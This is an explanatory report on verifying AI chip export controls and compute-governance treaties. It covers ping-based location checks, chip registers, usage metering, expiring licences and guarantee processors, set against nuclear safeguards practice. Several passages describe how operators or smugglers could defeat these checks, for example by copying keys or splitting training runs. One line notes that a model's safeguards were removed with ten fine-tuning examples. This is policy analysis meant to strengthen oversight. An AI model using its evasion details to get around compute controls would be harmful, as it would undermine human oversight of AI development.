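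US rules now also distinguish where a chip is from who uses it. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China. A chip could therefore pass every location check while its operator broke the rule.

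Chip owners may welcome the check because it reveals little. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, says pinging would not expose an owner's models, data or computations.

A missing reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may have failed, its owner may have retired it or disconnected it from the internet for security, or someone may be smuggling it. The last good reply shows where the chip was at that moment, but within a day or two it could be almost anywhere an aircraft flies.

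A fast reply proves only that something holding the chip's key was near the server. If an operator copied the key, a small device in the approved country could answer for a chip on another continent. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each processor by distinctive physical features of its hardware instead. The method recognised processors with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

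### A register of expected locations

An investigator can do little with a chip's location without a record of where the chip is supposed to be. IAPS describes a central register that would hold an identifier for each chip, such as its serial number, along with the buyer and the place or country of installation. Similarly, every mobile phone has an identity number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen handsets.

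Unlike a list of stolen phones, a chip register would need to include every exported chip, and each chip would have to be entered before it left the exporter. If chips were registered only when they first replied to a location check, a smuggler could divert new servers before anyone switched them on, and nobody would notice they were missing.

Bloomberg reported finding Nvidia Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed shipping the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. With a complete register and regular pings, officials could have noticed soon after delivery that the servers had never responded to a ping from Malaysia.

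Keeping the register accurate would take as much work as setting it up. Owners resell chips, move them between buildings and send them away for repair, and an entry that missed one of these changes would make an honest owner look like a smuggler. The seller and the buyer could each record a transfer, which would make it harder for one of them to invent a sale.

### CSET's preference for pings backed by inspectors

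CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise published with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026, compares the available methods for checking where a chip is. It covers physical inspections, inspections by mail and by video, inventory software, and three kinds of geolocation (using satellites, surrounding networks or pings). It requires a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

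Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security and that some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. With a video inspection, for instance, the owner holds the camera and could film somebody else's racks.

CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to investigate the leads it produces. Pings scale better than inspections as the number of chips grows. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one guess about how much smuggling there is. But the scenarios all come from the same model, so running more of them would not reveal a form of evasion that the model leaves out.

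CSET recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip ought to be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without it, every reseller would hold part of the record, and a smuggler would need only one careless or dishonest reseller. CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark and reporting servers to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer that ran them would be reporting on its own customers.

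Under CSET's proposal, companies could at first use any method that met the criteria, instead of being required to use pinging. After a trial period, BIS could require the best method or continue to let companies choose.

CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs, but that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise said that no one can know how much smuggling the extra costs would deter. IAPS had been more optimistic and thought that timing checks could be "invaluable" to the authorities with little other investment. Both accept that a capable adversary could get around the checks. CSET's emphasis on follow-up inspections seems the sounder response, because a server can't determine why a chip isn't responding.

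### What Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia already runs a service that collects some of the information a regulator would want. The company presented it in December 2025 as optional software for managing data centres, and made it generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence (Nvidia, 2026). It is free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre processors.

The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent reads power use, temperature, workload, memory traffic, the condition of the connections between chips, hardware errors and software versions, and sends this data to Nvidia's cloud service. It can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

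The service also performs attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it can only monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100. In attestation, the chip measures its own configuration and signs the measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the expected values, daily or on request, and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

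The evidence about location is weaker. Nvidia's technical description says that customers can view their chips by "compute zones", which include groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. It does not mention timing replies from landmark servers. However, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites the site's December 2025 report on Nvidia software that estimates location from network delays and other data. If the location comes only from the customer's enrolment, it is a declaration, and the signature on the attestation proves which chip sent the report but not where the chip is. If Nvidia also times the replies, an outsider would need to know how many servers it uses and where they are to judge the result.

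On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI processors) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia says the tool lets these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware had relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners.

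The requirement covers few chips compared with the estimated 450,000 smuggled, and it leaves out many kinds of buyer. An investigation by the research group C4ADS, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that smugglers had bought processors through research initiatives and shell companies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a Bloomberg report of a deal in which more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. A rule for neoclouds would have covered these buyers only if they also rented out computing.

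Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty for providers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. A customer that shows its own results to an auditor is much like the nuclear operators whose instruments inspectors had to share, although the signed attestation makes some of the results harder to falsify.

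The dispute over Megaspeed illustrates CSET's case for an independent operator. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer, is under investigation in the United States and Singapore for suspected diversion, and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its processors there. He may be right, but Nvidia sold the chips, and a count by a body with no stake in the sale would be more credible.

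### Following up a lead

Nuclear inspectors rarely treat a remote signal as proof of a violation. At Rokkasho, for example, they investigate the discrepancies that the computer flags. Location checks would need the same follow-up, because most chips that stopped responding would probably have done so for innocent reasons.

Suppose a register covers 100,000 chips. In a given month, 1% of them are silent because of faults, maintenance or retirement, and another 250 are silent because they were smuggled. The regulator then has 1,250 silent chips to investigate, of which one in five was smuggled. Visiting every site would be a poor use of inspectors, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained.

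Grouping the leads would help inspectors decide which to follow up first. Faults tend to be scattered, so 250 chips from the same buyer going silent in the same week would be a higher priority for a visit than 250 single failures at different companies. IAPS expects regulators to monitor groups of chips for similar reasons. It also suggests watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual round-trip time, which might mean someone has moved the chip, or only that the data centre has a new internet connection. Smugglers who knew about the grouping could remove chips a few at a time, but that would slow them down.

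At the data centre, inspectors would compare the chips with the register. They don't have to check them all if they choose a random sample. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at the site and 5% of them are missing. The chance that a sample of 60 includes at least one missing chip is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

If only 1% of the chips were missing, the same sample would have a 45% chance of including one of them, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to raise that chance to 95%. They have to draw the sample from the register, because a sample taken from the racks would leave out any missing chips.

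Serial numbers alone would be weak evidence, because an operator could put false labels on cheaper hardware. Inspectors could disconnect each selected chip's server from the outside network and then have the chip sign a random number, so that the signature would have to come from inside the room. The operator would lose a little computing time on each server, which is easier to accept than shutting down the whole site.

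Pings would also make it harder for a site to borrow chips for the day of an inspection, without requiring the simultaneous visits that nuclear inspectors use to detect borrowed fuel. The register would show which site each borrowed chip belonged to, and the regulator would notice remotely if the lender's chips stopped responding to pings on the day of the visit.

### Announced audits and surprise visits

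The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would accept "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination as one kind of chip security mechanism. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this wording from the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't require surprise visits like those in nuclear inspections, so a company could move incriminating equipment off site before an audit.

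The nuclear comparison only partly fits. Inspectors who visit a centrifuge hall unannounced look mainly for pipes or material that should not be there, whereas inspectors at an approved data centre would mostly look for missing chips. An operator who has sold chips to a buyer in China can't easily get them back, however much notice the inspectors give. Announced audits could therefore detect permanent diversion reasonably well, if inspectors test the chips and don't just read the labels.

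Advance notice of an inspection helps an operator more in other situations. The operator of an unapproved data centre could remove smuggled chips before the inspectors came. An operator who had lent servers to someone abroad could recall them before an audit, and if audits took place every January, the borrower could use them for most of the year.

Frequent pings would close most of that gap. If servers spent eleven months in another country, their replies would be late or missing for that whole time, and shipping them back for the audit would not erase the record. Daily checks also leave far less time between observations than occasional unannounced visits to an enrichment plant.

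Surprise visits would then be most useful where reply times are a poor guide to a chip's location, such as at data centres close to a forbidden border or on networks cut off from the internet. They would also be the best way to detect a copied key. The servers would keep recording a pass as long as prompt replies arrived, even if the chip had left its rack, but an inspector could see that it was missing.

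## Metering, licensing and limiting what a chip does

To detect or prevent forbidden training, someone has to measure or restrict what a chip computes. Proposals range from simple counters to a second processor that can block a job.

### Counting operations

A usage meter takes readings inside the chip and keeps a running total. The simplest meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, to show how long the chip has run. A count of operations is closer to what laws and treaty proposals limit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking this count from the chip's performance counters or the code it executes, or estimating it from power use. Power readings are less exact, but an operator can't easily falsify them without altering the hardware, so they could be used to check the counters.

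Counting gets harder when thousands of chips train one model together, because they keep passing results back and forth. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the second chip reports only a total of 3,000, the first adds that to its own 2,000 and arrives at 5,000, although only 3,000 took place. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by putting a counter on each chip's data connection and keeping a separate entry for every chip:

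1. Each chip restarts with empty memory, takes a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. Whenever it sends data, it attaches its whole list of counts.
3. The receiving chip adds any entries that its own list lacks, and keeps the higher figure where both lists have one.
4. When results leave the cluster, a signed certificate with the list goes with them.

For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips exchange anyway.

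Data from outside the cluster is the weak point, because an operator could stop a run just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into another run as if it were ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor vouch for outside data, or that the data be delayed before it enters the cluster. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a delay of three months, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs in sequence, and the delays between them would total more than two years.

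Metering also misses dangerous changes that need very little computation, and a limit on the number of operations would not prevent them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

### Certifying a workload

A developer can report the correct total of operations and still misstate what they were used for. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a developer claims that 80% of a data centre's computing serves users and 20% goes to training, when all of it is one large training run. Workload attestation is meant to establish which job the operations belonged to.

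The quickest version to introduce runs in software on the server. When the operator loads the code, model and data, the server's processor and the AI chip use their stored keys to sign a record of them. An auditor with the full logs can then check them against the signatures. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing such records in 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the system software also check a model's safety test results. But a signature proves only that the recorded software ran, and the owner can start the same chip with other software that makes no record.

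Full logs would also expose trade secrets. To reveal less, the chip could store a digital fingerprint of its memory at random moments, while the operator keeps the contents. An inspector later picks some of these moments, and the operator has to produce contents that match the fingerprints, plus the code and data that turn one set of contents into the next. This works on the same principle as the mailbox for uranium cylinders.

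A trusted processor inside the data centre could do the checking without showing an auditor anything. The operator would declare each calculation, and the processor would repeat a random sample. Petrie and Aarne think it would be useful if the processor could match one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If each false declaration had a 1 in 192 chance of falling in the sample, the chance of catching at least one in 1,000 would be:

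1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.5%

Each chip would produce about 10 kilobytes of declarations per second. For 100,000 chips, that is a gigabyte every second, so many processors would have to share the analysis. Nobody has built this system, and Petrie and Aarne say it needs significant research.

Cryptography can in principle prove a claim about a calculation without special hardware and without revealing the data, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. Nvidia's H100 can already isolate and attest to work on a single chip. Ansari considers this suitable for limited checks but not for certifying a frontier training run, which uses hundreds or thousands of chips. Nvidia has indicated that its later products will cover jobs spread over many chips.

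### Licences that run out

Offline licensing turns the meter into a limit. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. The regulator issues a small signed file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip then follows four steps:

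1. It looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence names this chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It records the number as used and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. It deducts cycles as it runs. At zero it stops and looks for another licence.

The operator can request a licence by email and load the file by hand. The regulator can stop a chip by withholding its next licence, without sending the chip a command.

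How soon the chip stops depends on the size of the licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, while Petrie and Aarne discuss licences that last three months. Suppose a smuggler has a cluster of 10,000 chips and one unused licence for each when the regulator refuses to issue more. Assume that each chip runs continuously at 2 billion cycles a second and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With Petrie's licence, the cluster runs for:

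10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁹) = 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days

| | Petrie's example licence | Three-month licence |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | 10¹⁵ | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Running time after refusal | 5.8 days | 90 days |
| Operations the cluster completes in that time | 2 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Running time with five unused licences per chip | 29 days | 450 days |

With the three-month licence, the smuggler could finish a training run three times the size at which the European Union presumes systemic risk, while the smaller licence would stop the cluster at a fifth of that threshold.

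Stockpiled licences extend both times, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. His design also helps against smuggling, because a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current licence. Chips shipped to another country therefore arrive with no allowance unless the smuggler has unused licences for them. A cluster that changes hands without moving would keep its current allowance. In either case, the countdown starts only when the regulator learns of the diversion and stops issuing licences.

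Shorter licences are safer but harder to administer, because every honest owner has to renew more often. They may also exhaust the chip's secure memory, which Petrie estimates might have room to record only tens or hundreds of used licences. Over five years of continuous use, a chip would need about 315 licences of 5.8 days but only about 20 of three months.

Designers must also decide what happens when the allowance reaches zero. Petrie's chip stops completely. Ansari describes a design from the US research organisation RAND in which an expired chip falls to 1% of its normal performance, so 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. Intel already sells a comparable arrangement, Intel On Demand, in which a licence unlocks processor features. This shows that licensing can work commercially, although an ordinary Intel customer has much less reason to break it than a state that can't buy AI chips.

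Licensing also depends on a few secrets and on sound firmware. *Resourced Authority* notes that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority. Anyone who stole the key could license every chip, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A chip accepts any signed firmware version newer than the minimum stored in its memory, so one faulty release could let every chip whose minimum predates it escape licensing.

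Firmware is also exposed to physical attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a successor to Petrie's design, with thousands of small security blocks scattered across a new chip. According to Ansari, each block would check licences and halt a piece of essential circuitry when the licensed allowance ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the number in an H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against known attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advocates firmware locks as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but doesn't present them as a replacement for export controls.

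Petrie's licence counts every clock cycle the same, whether the job is permitted or forbidden. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of operations instead, which governments could decline to renew if they wanted to pause AI development. But a budget for each chip doesn't by itself limit a training run, because a developer with ten times as many chips has ten times the budget.

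### Limiting which chips can work together

The fixed set limits the size of a cluster by letting a list of named chips exchange data at full speed while keeping their links to any other chip slow. Ansari mentions a proposal, which began with a BIS request for comments, to keep traffic with chips outside the set below 1 gigabyte a second. The fast links between H100 chips can carry 900 gigabytes a second. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that limits on cluster size could restrict high-risk training without affecting smaller jobs.

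Each chip could encrypt what it sends and give the key only to a list of approved chips, so that other chips couldn't read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on the H100's fast links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and dedicated circuits might reduce this.

The same list could be used for reporting, without limiting which chips can connect. Before a job began, the chips would send a regulator a record of the others they were connected to. This would be like an inspector walking through a cascade hall to check whether anyone has joined two cascades. The fixed set would be more like a plant whose cascades nobody could join.

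The main threat to the fixed set is training that needs less communication. A model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A chip could send this in about 0.02 seconds over the fast link, but would need 20 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the chips had to exchange it every few seconds, they would spend most of their time waiting. Ansari cites a decentralised training run, INTELLECT-1, that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 20-second transfer would take less than 1% of the time.

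It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. Ansari also found no published analysis of which speed limit would prevent a frontier run while still permitting legitimate scientific computing. A regulator who set a limit now would be guessing, and better training methods could soon make that limit obsolete.

### A processor that enforces agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine most of these functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure containing the AI chip and a second, simpler processor. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. It checks them against a set of rules and can sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than X operations" without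 revealing the exact number.

If the owner or a group of states chose to enable enforcement, the guarantee processor could reject jobs that broke the rules. It could also block the chip if the owner missed a regular update, for example one every three months.

The parties would control the rules through signatures. A change might need signatures from a certain number of states in a group, with more required for a major change than for a small adjustment. To reassure buyers, designers could guarantee a minimum level of performance that nobody could revoke. But fixing a security flaw in that guaranteed minimum would require the owner's cooperation.

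Reporting what a chip has done would also require less of the hardware than enforcing rules about what it will do. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that shows signs of interference is enough for reporting. For enforcement, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an attacker can get past the controls. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect flexHEGs to have their most distinctive advantages in international governance. The attacker in that setting may be a state with its own chip laboratories.

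The rules can fail even if nobody breaches the enclosure. Software that recognises forbidden jobs by their general pattern will sometimes stop a permitted one, and the job's owner may not want to reveal the details needed to correct the mistake. An operator who doesn't mind the regulator noticing can also keep altering a forbidden job until the software allows it.

Claims for the technology have become more modest. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) suggested that the technology would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought fully automatic on-device checking was unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. Petrie and Aarne also assume that outsiders can inspect randomly chosen hardware. The nuclear record supports the later view, since even Rokkasho's instruments have not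 replaced inspectors.

### What exists and what is only designed

Ansari's taxonomy from April 2026 covers seven mechanisms for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each on a four-point scale, with two ratings where versions differ:

- currently deployable: working prototypes or products exist
- near-term: the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research
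- requires R&D: the idea is plausible but has no working prototype
- speculative: nobody has shown a clear way to build it

Ansari also judges how well each mechanism would suit a treaty with an international inspectorate:

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Fit for a treaty | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Strong | Debugging counters in products |
| Workload attestation | Requires R&D | With caveats | Attestation for single chips in products |
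| Licensing enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | With caveats | Designs |
| Fixed set, enforced on the chip | Speculative | With caveats | Designs |
| FlexHEG statements | Requires R&D | Strong | A prototype that measures power use |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Strong | Designs |
| Monitoring a site's power use | Currently deployable, for coarse detection | Strong | Ordinary electricity metering |
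| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Strong | No new technology needed |

Most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty have therefore not been built. When Ansari wrote, nobody had fabricated the guarantee processor or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. The flexHEG prototype, which Petrie and Aarne mention briefly, measures power use at high resolution. It demonstrates one possible input, but not the rule-checking processor or the enclosure.

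Power monitoring and physical inspection are exceptions to the general finding, and they are the closest to what nuclear inspectors already do. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on them, although they can't show which model a data centre is training.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than the public record suggests. The optimistic estimates call for similar caution, since Petrie wrote or co-wrote many of the designs. In 2024 he thought firmware licensing could reach existing chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing as needing R&D. The obstacle may not be technical, since no government had required such licensing and chipmakers had little reason to restrict their own products.

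Hardware built into new chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a chipmaker starts work until chips with the new features replace older ones in frontier AI development. If work began at the end of 2026, the new chips would replace the older ones between 2030 and 2034. Exporters can require such features only because advanced chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries. Ansari estimates that this concentration could erode by about 2032 or last until about 2036. If work starts late, exporters may no longer have the power to require the features by the time they are ready.

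### Observing a plant and switching it off

The IAEA's instruments record what happens in a plant, but the agency has no power to disable the plant remotely, as Ansari notes. Unattended monitoring is therefore a close precedent for usage meters and workload attestation on AI chips, while safeguards offer no precedent for disabling chips remotely.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to withholding a chip's licence is withholding fuel. If a supplier stops deliveries, a power reactor can run only until its fuel runs out. But the supplier makes that decision outside safeguards, and the host may be able to buy fuel elsewhere, whereas only the holder of the signing key can renew a chip's licence.

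Disabling chips also makes mistakes much more harmful. The IAEA's advisers accept false alarms in up to 5% of cases, which is tolerable because an alarm leads to questions and new measurements. If each alarm shut down a data centre, the same rate would close up to one honest site in 20.

There is a serious argument for going beyond the nuclear precedent, because prevention may matter more for AI chips than it does in a nuclear plant. Diverted plutonium still exists, so inspectors who miss the loss this year may find a discrepancy next year. A finished computation leaves no stock to measure, and the owner can copy and hide the model it produced. By the time inspectors discovered the training run, there might be nothing left to recover. Petrie and colleagues add that automatic enforcement could work where deterrence fails, against terrorists who don't fear punishment or powerful states that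 can resist it.

The lack of a physical stock is partly a record-keeping problem, which signed logs could reduce. The ease of copying a model is harder to deal with, because neither a perfect log nor switching off the chips would bring a copied model back. Offline licensing prevents only runs that would outlast the remaining licences, and the three-month licence in the example above left enough time for a very large run. To prevent a forbidden run from starting, the chip would have to check each job in advance. The guarantee processor is supposed to do this, but it is one of the least tested proposals.

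For the next few years, then, the case for monitoring is stronger. A host state might agree to monitoring but refuse any means of disabling its chips, and it would have trouble confirming that monitoring was all it had received. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 appears to have the security features that offline licensing needs. If so, a later firmware update could add a licence requirement to a chip sold with only a reporting function.

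## Tampering with built-in instruments, in plants and in chips

An inspector's camera in a nuclear plant is mounted on the operator's wall and usually runs on the operator's electricity. The operator's staff can reach it when the inspectors are away. A chip that reports on its own use is in much the same position, except that the party being monitored normally owns the chip. In both fields, outsiders need a reason to trust readings from an instrument that the inspected party has had access to for months.

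### How inspectors protect equipment they leave behind

Most nuclear protections reveal tampering instead of preventing it. The simplest is the metal seal, which the IAEA has used in various forms for more than 50 years (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021, *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use*). An inspector threads a wire through a container's closed lid or an instrument's housing and joins the ends inside a small cap with unique markings on its inner surface. According to the IAEA, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage at a later visit, then cuts the wire and takes the seal back to headquarters for further examination.

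The inspector therefore leaves the plant without a final answer. The IAEA has since developed a seal that inspectors can check on site. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, has hard-to-copy patterns etched into its parts, and needs no tools or batteries. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, inspectors can return to a seal years later, and in 2021 they verified more than 17,000 seals, including some on the agency's own monitoring equipment.

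A seal doesn't show who opened a container or why. If the seal breaks, even by accident, inspectors have to repeat measurements that Sandia, a US national laboratory, calls complicated and time-consuming. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) summarises an agreement under which the IAEA may apply seals or install its own cameras only where its detailed arrangements with the state allow it.

Seals protect only the openings they close, so inspectors also put instruments in tamper-indicating enclosures, housings that show damage if someone breaks into them. The IAEA's newer cameras have such housings, and long-lasting batteries keep them recording if the power fails. The IAEA has counted more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors in use worldwide.

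The instruments can also sign their data with a cryptographic key, so that inspectors can detect any later change to a picture or reading. But a signature doesn't prove that the instrument had a clear view. At Rokkasho, six underwater cameras in the unloading area let inspectors confirm that transport casks leave empty and that nothing is shielding the nearby radiation detectors.

Each instrument also sends state-of-health signals, which report whether the instrument's parts are working. Without these signals, an inspector who received no alarms from a motion sensor would not know whether nothing had moved or the sensor had failed.

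For material that is hard to reach, the LASCAR forum recommended two independent systems, so that inspectors would not have to remeasure the material if one failed. If a camera and a seal each fail in one inspection period out of 100, and the causes are unrelated, both will fail in the same period only once in 10,000. Two cameras on the same power supply would not offer that protection, because one power fault could stop both.

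All these measures depend on inspectors returning or receiving the data remotely. Until someone examines it, a broken seal reveals nothing.

### Authentication at Rokkasho

Rokkasho's inspectors share many instruments with the Japanese state inspectorate, and some with the operator. They can use data from this equipment only with authentication, which is assurance to the inspector that the data are genuine. Ehinger and Johnson list what it has to establish:

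- The data come from a known source, and nobody has altered, removed or replaced them.
- The operator can't use the shared data to adjust its declarations.
- The state can't use its knowledge of the equipment to help the operator defeat the inspection.
- For instruments that run unattended, the assurance is as strong as banks and intelligence agencies expect for sensitive messages.

The IAEA normally withholds its verification data until the operator has made its declaration, because an operator could use even correct readings to hide missing material. Suppose an operator has secretly removed 2 kg of plutonium from a batch of 100 kg. If it sees the inspectors' reading of 98 kg before declaring its own figure, it can declare 98 kg and the two will agree. Under this rule, the operator needs an accounting system that can produce figures quickly.

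Inspectors authenticate the equipment in several ways. They run cables through protected conduits and test them with portable instruments. They can check a fixed pressure gauge against one they bring, or test a radiation detector with a source they have kept under seal. They also compare readings from neighbouring tanks and take random samples at short notice.

The sampling system was a particular problem because it belongs to the operator. The IAEA added equipment that tracks each of its vials from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back, and confirms that the sample came from the right tank. Inspectors also have their own detectors next to the operator's to measure the metal casings left over after the fuel dissolves. The two sets use different measurement methods, so the same falsified signal would not work on both.

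Some sources of data need less protection than others. On each line that feeds fuel to the shears, inspectors can read the assemblies' serial numbers through two unauthenticated cameras that belong to the operator. These cameras supplement other cameras and radiation detectors that inspectors trust more.

Johnson and Ehinger recommend that an outside party test every system for weaknesses, including those that only the IAEA uses. They think earlier testing could have avoided much of the costly work of adding authentication at Rokkasho. Chip designers would need to run such tests before production.

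### Certification and the host's suspicions

The host, by contrast, wants certification, which is assurance that an instrument does only what the two sides agreed and leaks no secrets. Each side has reason to distrust equipment that the other last held in private, because the other could have altered it. If an inspectorate built an enrichment monitor in its own laboratory and delivered it under seal, inspectors would have good reason to trust it, but the operator could not rule out a hidden function that recorded details of the centrifuges. If the operator built the monitor instead, inspectors would worry about hidden functions that falsified its readings.

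Hosts also want to know that an instrument can't disrupt the plant. Johnson and Ehinger advise against physically connecting the inspectors' data system at Rokkasho to the systems that run the process. Without that connection, inspectors can't interfere with production, even by mistake, and the operator doesn't have to rely on their assurances.

Designing the instrument jointly can reduce suspicion on both sides. The parties agree on what it measures, choose the parts together and examine the software before installation. Each can then put its own seal on the finished unit, so that neither can open it alone without leaving evidence. This takes time, and each side needs people who understand the equipment well enough to find something the other has hidden.

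Random selection helps with the next difficulty, which is that a finished instrument may differ from the approved design. Suppose the inspectorate delivers 20 identical units, and the host chooses 10 at random to take apart and 10 to install. If the inspectorate has altered two of them, the chance that both escape examination is:

10/20 × 9/19 = 24%

With five altered units, the chance that all of them escape detection falls to under 2%. A single altered unit would still have a 50% chance of escaping, so the method works best when being caught once would do serious damage to whoever made the alteration. It also assumes that the host's experts would recognise an alteration if they saw one.

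Buyers of AI chips could examine random samples too. If a maker had put a secret function into every chip of a model, the buyer would need to examine only one, provided the buyer's laboratory could find the function among billions of transistors. If only a few chips had it, the buyer would need to examine many, and taking a chip apart usually destroys it.

Chipmakers are unlikely to publish the full design of a processor, because competitors could copy it. Petrie and Aarne therefore favour putting the verification functions in a small separate processor, the guarantee processor of their flexHEG proposal, and publishing only that processor's design. Anyone could study the design, and experts from different states could compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. A small processor built for this job would also be easier to check than one optimised for speed.

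They also suggest having three manufacturers make the guarantee processors. Each device would contain one processor from each manufacturer, and the three would decide by majority, so one dishonest manufacturer could not falsify the result. However, Petrie and Aarne note that adding suppliers may increase the risk that one compromised processor sabotages the chip.

Open designs and random samples give assurance about a device as it was when examined, but its software can change later. If a chip accepts an update, the buyer has to examine the new version before relying much on the earlier assurance. The inspectorate has to examine it too, since an update could also weaken the reports.

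### How a chip protects its own reports

A chip can't carry a wire seal on each of its circuits, so its defences start with a root of trust. This is a small part of the hardware that outsiders have to trust before they can check anything else. On Nvidia's H100, it depends on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to a RAND report that Ansari cites. The checks then build on one another:

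1. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. This is called secure boot.
2. On chips with rollback protection, it also rejects firmware older than a stored minimum version, so that an owner can't bring back a version with known flaws.
3. The chip signs its attestation with a protected key, and an outside service checks it.

Like the markings inside a metal seal, a fused key ties a report to one physical object. The key is more convenient because the service can check it remotely at any time. But copying the key might leave no damage on the original chip.

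Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that cryptographic methods built into hardware can't be changed if they become unsafe. The owner then has to replace the hardware. The IAEA, by contrast, can redesign its seals and put the new ones on old containers.

These checks protect mainly against altered software. To protect against physical interference, Petrie and Aarne consider several kinds of secure enclosure:

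| Enclosure | What happens if someone breaks in | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | The damage remains visible for an inspector to find | Someone has to inspect it |
| With a key derived from the enclosure itself | The damage changes the enclosure's physical properties, and the chip can no longer produce the key | Too slow to stop some attacks without additional sensors |
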